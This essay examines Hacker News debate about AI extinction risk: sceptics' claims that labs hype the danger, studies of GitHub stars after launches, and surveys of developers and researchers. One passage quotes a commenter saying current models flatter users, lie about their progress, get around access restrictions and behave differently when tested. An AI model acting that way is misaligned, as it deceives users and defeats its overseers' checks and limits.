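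Resignations are harder to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 with a warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer gained anything from a higher valuation. Pirate Wires later reported that he was getting help booking interviews from a public relations firm that also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI will kill everyone. That would make Coxon a campaigner with professional help rather than a salesman for Anthropic.

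Other departures are weaker evidence. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described two that February, but one researcher was leaving partly to write poetry and the other cited ethical concerns, which may not have included extinction. Staff who stay have jobs to protect. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10% within a decade. If this was advertising, it angered at least one reader. The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted Hubinger in a post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

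It is therefore very hard to argue that nobody at these companies believes the warnings. Sceptics can still make the narrower claim that a company can exploit a fear its staff sincerely hold, and that sincere people can be wrong. In the GPT-2 thread, oathvz asked what a lab could publish that readers would accept as genuine. Someone answered that it was almost impossible, a position that leaves a sceptic unable to learn anything from what the labs publish.

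### Present harms

Cegłowski ended his talk by discussing people who use AI to exploit others or carelessly build immoral behaviour into automated systems. Commenters have since raised other concerns. In October 2025, softwaredoug proposed that people put 5% of their worry into AI safety and 95% into climate change. In the Marcus thread, phillipcarter wanted to discuss a billionaire using language models for propaganda, and Animats wanted to discuss the millions of military drones that Ukraine and Russia make each year.

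This is an argument about priorities, and it doesn't need extinction to be impossible. softwaredoug's 5% would be a lot of worry by most people's standards. Criticising the talk, smaudet argued that pointing to other problems doesn't show that this one is small. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center for AI Safety said that governments need to deal with both immediate harms and extinction risk. That leaves open how to divide limited money and attention between them. The sceptics have a point there, and neither side in these threads tries to settle it with numbers.

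### What has changed since 2016

Commenters still worry about who controls AI, emphasize present harms and draw comparisons with religion. They also still complain about text prediction, despite METR's numbers.

Arguments that relied on AI being weak have aged worst. Cegłowski based one argument in his talk on what AI could do at the time, and a user who went through the talk in 2026 wrote only that this argument "didn't age well". Even WhyOhWhyQ, who claims to be among the biggest AI haters on the site, already considers the coding assistant Claude Code a general intelligence and expects a powerful one within twenty years. That is only one person, but it shows that someone can loathe AI products and still be very impressed by them.

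The old fear that an AI would grant wishes with disastrous literalness, like a genie, has also faded. In June 2026, dan-robertson noted that language models have roughly the opposite problem, since they are generally pretty good at understanding what people mean but often bad at carrying it out. From this sort of evidence, zarzavat concluded that keeping AI on our side had turned out easier than people feared, a newer reason for calm. ToValueFunfetti thought this premature because current models flatter users, lie about their progress, get around access restrictions and behave differently when they notice a test.

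The marketing objection gained force once companies had models to sell. Another prominent argument in 2026 was over whether anyone can stop AI development. ctoth wrote that physics allows these machines, so somebody will build them whatever Anthropic and OpenAI do. mbgerring called inevitability a lie, because the work depends on billions of dollars that a few very rich people choose to spend. somesortofthing suggested a treaty between the United States and China, arguing that data centres are hard to hide. aidenn0 doubted that anyone could stop the development, but complained that the people warning about it were also doing their best to speed it up, which leaves everyone less time to work out what to do.

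## Whether exposure on Hacker News changes what developers do or believe

The best evidence that Hacker News changes what anyone does is about starring projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Developers keep each project there in a repository, which other users can star to bookmark it publicly. Two studies followed AI projects on GitHub around the time somebody posted them on Hacker News. The studies cover software launches, not AI risk, but they are relevant because starring a project takes so little effort. If Hacker News couldn't get programmers to do that, it would be unlikely to change their views on AI risk.

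### Stars after a launch

In *Launch-Day Diffusion*, Kraishan (2025) tracked 138 repositories of AI tools that users posted to Hacker News in 2024 and 2025. The average repository gained 121 stars within a day of the post, 189 within two days and 289 within a week. The medians were much lower, because a few launches went viral and pulled the averages up.

This is an event study, a comparison of a measure just before and just after a dated event. Kraishan took the time of the Hacker News post as zero and looked at star counts for seven days on either side. The quantity of interest is

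$$\text{effect of the post} = \text{stars gained after it} - \text{stars the project would have gained anyway}$$

Kraishan measured how many stars projects gained after a Hacker News post, but not how many they would have gained without it. Star counts were flat before the post, but this doesn't show that Hacker News caused the jump, because developers often announce a project everywhere at once. A launch on Twitter, Reddit and a mailing list would produce the same pattern even if Hacker News contributed nothing. Similar projects that launched without a Hacker News post would give some idea of how many stars to expect anyway, but the study has no such comparison group, and Kraishan acknowledges that the design can't establish causation. It would still be surprising if none of the jump came from Hacker News, since a popular post can send thousands of visitors to a page.

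The study's predictions are less convincing. Kraishan reports that "pre-launch" information explains nearly half the variation in a week's growth, but the strongest predictor is the post's score on Hacker News, which nobody knows before launch. Some results also differ between the text and the table. At 48 hours, one model has a negative R² in the text, meaning it does worse than guessing the average every time, but an R² of 0.61 in the table. The other model's average error at seven days is 92.5 stars in the text and 76.5 in the table. Kraishan tested both models on only 28 repositories.

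Kraishan also found no advantage to the Show HN label. The estimate was 119 fewer stars at 48 hours (standard error 138), with a 95% range from about 390 fewer to 150 more, so the label could help or hurt a lot.

*Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample, 2,195 stories about AI projects from May 2022 to May 2024, and tracked 1,814 repositories. By matching account names, the researchers found that at least 471 posters were promoting their own project. They report this as 19%, although 471 is 21% of 2,195. The abstract claims that at least 19% of AI developers promoted their projects on Hacker News, but the sample can't support this because it leaves out developers who never posted.

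Most reactions were neutral, and positive ones outnumbered negative ones throughout the two years. The stories averaged about two direct comments each, so many launches got hardly any discussion.

Stars, forks (copies that other developers make of a project) and contributors all rose after the posts. The test compares the month before a post with the month after, and covers only the 163 projects that were at least six months old when they appeared on Hacker News. The age limit sensibly excludes the burst of activity around a project's creation, but not around later launches. A developer might post an old project on the day a new version comes out, and an outsider might post one because it's already spreading elsewhere. Stars would then rise without help from Hacker News, and monthly data can't show whether the rise began before the post. The paper's conclusion also lists code changes among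 the significant increases, but the test found significant increases only in stars, forks and contributors.

An experiment on Reddit shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead badly. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes giving users awards for their posts and then measuring how much they wrote. Activity fell after the awards, but it also fell in the control group. People who have just posted are often in a busy spell, and a lull tends to follow. Without the control group, the awards would have seemed to reduce activity. For GitHub projects, the same kind of comparison could overstate or understate the effect of appearing on Hacker News, depending on whether people post projects that are still growing or already at their peak.

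Hacker News staff could run a much better test with their second-chance pool of overlooked submissions. If they held back a random half of the pool, the difference in stars between the two halves would measure the effect of the extra exposure, regardless of what else the developers were doing that week.

Even a real gain in stars may not bring more users. In a field experiment, *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), researchers bought stars for randomly chosen repositories of new Python packages, raising the median from 0 to between 20 and 65. They found no detectable effect after three months. This suggests that the star count itself attracts few people. It doesn't show that a Hacker News launch is useless, because bought stars don't come with interested readers. In a February 2026 Hacker News thread, one developer said that a project that had got some attention there about a year earlier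 now gets hardly any traffic.

### More launches, less attention

A launch in 2026 has far more competition than most of the launches in these studies. Cnops (2026), in *Is Show HN Dead?*, counted about 4,800 Show HN posts in January 2026. About 37% of them stayed at one point, meaning they gained nothing from other users' votes, compared with 26% of other submissions. Cnops found that Show HN posts used to be less likely than other submissions to stay at one point. At busy times a post lasted an estimated 2.9 hours on the first page of the Show HN list, and the average post drew 3.1 comments.

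Many users blame "vibe coding", letting AI write a program with little human checking. hubraumhugo (2026), in *Show HN submissions tripled and are now mostly vibe-coded*, checked 500 Show HN pages for fifteen design habits typical of AI-made websites, such as coloured left borders. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that this measured how the pages looked, not how the code was written. The headline was later changed to say that the projects had the same vibe-coded look. hubraumhugo also noted that moderators have restricted Show HN posts from new accounts because of the volume of submissions.

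The surge in Show HN launches may also have made each one less persuasive. One Hacker News commenter had no objection to AI-aided coding but found the resulting launches boring, because their makers hadn't thought much about the problem and so had little to discuss. Before AI, the commenter wrote, Show HN let you talk to someone who had thought about a problem for much longer than you had. Such conversations seem more likely than a star count to change a developer's mind, and they have probably become harder to find.

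### How AI safety papers fare

Anthropic's paper *How does misalignment scale with model intelligence and task complexity?* had 240 points and 79 comments two days after it was posted on Hacker News, according to a copy of the site's story list from early February 2026. Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

The paper ranked ninth by points among the thirty stories on that page of the list. A site about shoelaces had 399 points, and a story about Microsoft staff starting to use Anthropic's coding assistant had 403. The Microsoft story also had 519 comments, more than six times as many as the paper. Readers may have had less to say about misalignment, but technical material often gets votes without much discussion. For example, an explanation of how a small program runs language models had 269 points and only 28 comments.

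At least one safety paper did well, scoring far higher than the 47-point threads about Bostrom's book and Marcus's estimate of doom. This may be because it was a research paper, or because many readers use Anthropic's products. One score isn't enough to tell which, and papers that got little attention on the new page would be hard to find.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how well safety papers usually do on Hacker News. A fair count would cover every safety paper that a few labs released in a year, including submissions that got only one point, and compare them with the same labs' papers on other subjects. It would still only measure how much interest the papers drew, not whether they persuaded anyone.

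### From attention to belief

Hacker News could influence opinion on AI risk by helping people discover material they would otherwise miss. A programmer who doesn't follow safety research might see the Anthropic paper on the front page and read it. The GitHub studies make this fairly plausible, because they suggest that a post leads at least some people to look at something new. But a visit is weak evidence of engagement, since many may last only seconds.

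The choice of stories could also affect which subjects seem important. If AI fills a third of the top stories, a regular reader may think AI matters more than databases or space travel. It's less clear that the same reader would worry more about extinction, because most of those stories might be about coding tools and company news. In that case, the site could make extinction seem like a side issue.

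Threads also supply arguments. Someone who has never thought about AI risk may leave with a reason to worry, such as instrumental convergence, or a reason not to, such as the claim that companies exaggerate the danger to sell products. Some arguments circulate for a long time, and users still refer people to Cegłowski's sceptical talk ten years after he gave it. This doesn't show that they persuade anyone, since readers may collect arguments for views they already hold.

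No published study appears to have measured Hacker News readers' opinions on AI risk before and after they read something there. The nearest parallel is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of people at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Audience members were asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Soares, who heads a research institute that warns about this risk, then spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for another 35, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.

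Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that is only one step on the scale, because people chose from seven wide ranges.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs, one lowered it, and the group's average rose by only 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

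The study had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Still, the study is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change some people's stated views. Regular Hacker News readers have probably met these arguments many times, so the small shift among well-informed attendees is likely a better guide to them than the large shift among newcomers. Their views could also shift the other way, because a thread has no main speaker and sceptics often write the first replies.

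### What developers and researchers tell surveys

Without a before-and-after study, the best alternative is to compare opinion on the site with opinion elsewhere. Surveys of developers mostly cover tools. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* had 30,903 responses, though fewer than half of respondents answered its questions about attitudes to AI. Surveys of AI researchers do cover extinction. The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known one in 2023, and according to the group's *FAQ*, four versions of its extinction question got similar answers. A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts to choose among 24 kinds of risk.

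| Who answered | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 2026 | How favourably they view using AI tools at work | 62% favourable, 21.5% unfavourable | Stack Overflow |
| Developers, 2026 | "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" at work | 48% when they can easily verify it, 12% not for most tasks | Stack Overflow |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | AI Impacts survey, quoted by Kestin and Soares |
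| AI experts, published 2026 | Which three risks they were "most concerned about" up to 2030 | 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralization | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |

Developers in the survey look friendlier to AI than Hacker News, where 42% of the top AI stories were negative in the last quarter of Perkel's data. But the survey was taken a year later and measures attitudes to AI tools, and a negative story can come from a satisfied customer. For example, the February list included "Anthropic is Down", with 151 points and 143 comments, and an outage mostly bothers people who use the product.

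Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that favourable views were more common among people who use AI every day, at 71%. It also reports that the share of developers with some trust in AI's output rose from 31% to 87% in a year, but the 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, so the rise is much less impressive than it sounds. The survey also changed its question about AI use in 2026, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, so part of any trend could come from the wording.

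None of this measures fear of extinction. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the programming-tools company JetBrains, reports that developers fear "losing control". AI safety researchers use that phrase for something much worse, but JetBrains was asking about AI in coding. The other main concerns were code quality, security and developers' own sense of competence.

There seems to be no survey of startup founders about extinction risk. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) found that about half of the tech workers surveyed felt amplified by AI and the other half felt shaken by it. The shaken half doubted their value and whether there was still a place for them, which are worries about careers rather than extinction.

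The figures for AI researchers are more relevant but old. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the extinction question but still used the 2023 survey for its human comparison. AI has improved quickly since 2023, so researchers' views could have changed a lot.

The form of the question also matters. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports on a University College London survey in which about 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their worries. This is a secondhand account on an obscure site, and its headline overstates the result, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily mention misinformation first. The question to the 272 experts covered only five years, so it would miss anyone who expects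 a catastrophe in the 2030s.

A Hacker News thread is more like an open-ended survey question than a request for a probability, because commenters write about whatever bothers them most that day. They may be fairly worried about extinction without mentioning it, so comparing them with the respondents to the 2023 survey would require asking them for a probability.

### Reddit and Visual Studio Code

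Opinion about AI depends heavily on where people discuss it. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 from communities about AI products and companies. Of these posts, 38% were negative and 20% positive. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% to 46%. Anthropic was the exception, with its negative share falling from 49% to 27% over two years.

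Reddit users soured on OpenAI while Hacker News stories about AI were also becoming more negative. One site could have influenced the other, but a simpler explanation is that people on both were reacting to the same products. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found large shifts around some releases. The share of posts about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that were negative rose by 16 percentage points after it released its R1 model. The improvement in Anthropic's reputation also suggests that many posters were judging particular products rather than AI as a whole.

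Programmers who report problems with Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, write about different things. In *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026) collected 43,806 reports mentioning AI terms from the editor's public issue tracker, dated from January 2021 to June 2026. In a hand-checked sample of 169 reports, with most irrelevant ones filtered out, about half concerned bugs and a fifth concerned productivity. Hallucination, in which a model makes things up, accounted for 2.4%, or about four reports.

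Issue trackers are poor evidence of whether these programmers care about hallucination, let alone extinction, because people go to them when sign-in fails or the billing is wrong. Rumriankit and colleagues warn against treating trackers and surveys as interchangeable. The same caution applies to Hacker News, where people go partly to argue.

### Why a match would prove little

If a new survey found that 30% of both Hacker News regulars and other developers consider extinction a serious risk, the result would not show whether the site had influenced either group. The view might have spread from the site through the profession, or both groups might have read the same news about resignations at Anthropic and used the same models at work, with no effect from Hacker News.

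A difference would be just as ambiguous. Suppose 40% of regulars and 20% of everyone else were worried about AI. Hacker News might have made the regulars worry, or worried people might spend more time there because they enjoy arguing about AI. If 50% of those regulars would have been worried without the site, its threads reduced their worry. Any gap the site creates can also shrink, because regulars who change their minds may persuade colleagues who have never visited it.

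Existing data would allow a better comparison. Stack Overflow asked developers about both Hacker News and AI in its 2025 survey, and it publishes each respondent's answers without names. Anyone could check whether regular users of the site are more hostile to AI tools than other developers of the same age, country and job. The result would still be a correlation, and it would not cover beliefs about extinction. To measure influence on belief, a researcher could recruit developers who rarely visit Hacker News, ask them the 2023 extinction question, pay a random half to read the site's AI threads for a month, and then ask everyone the question again.
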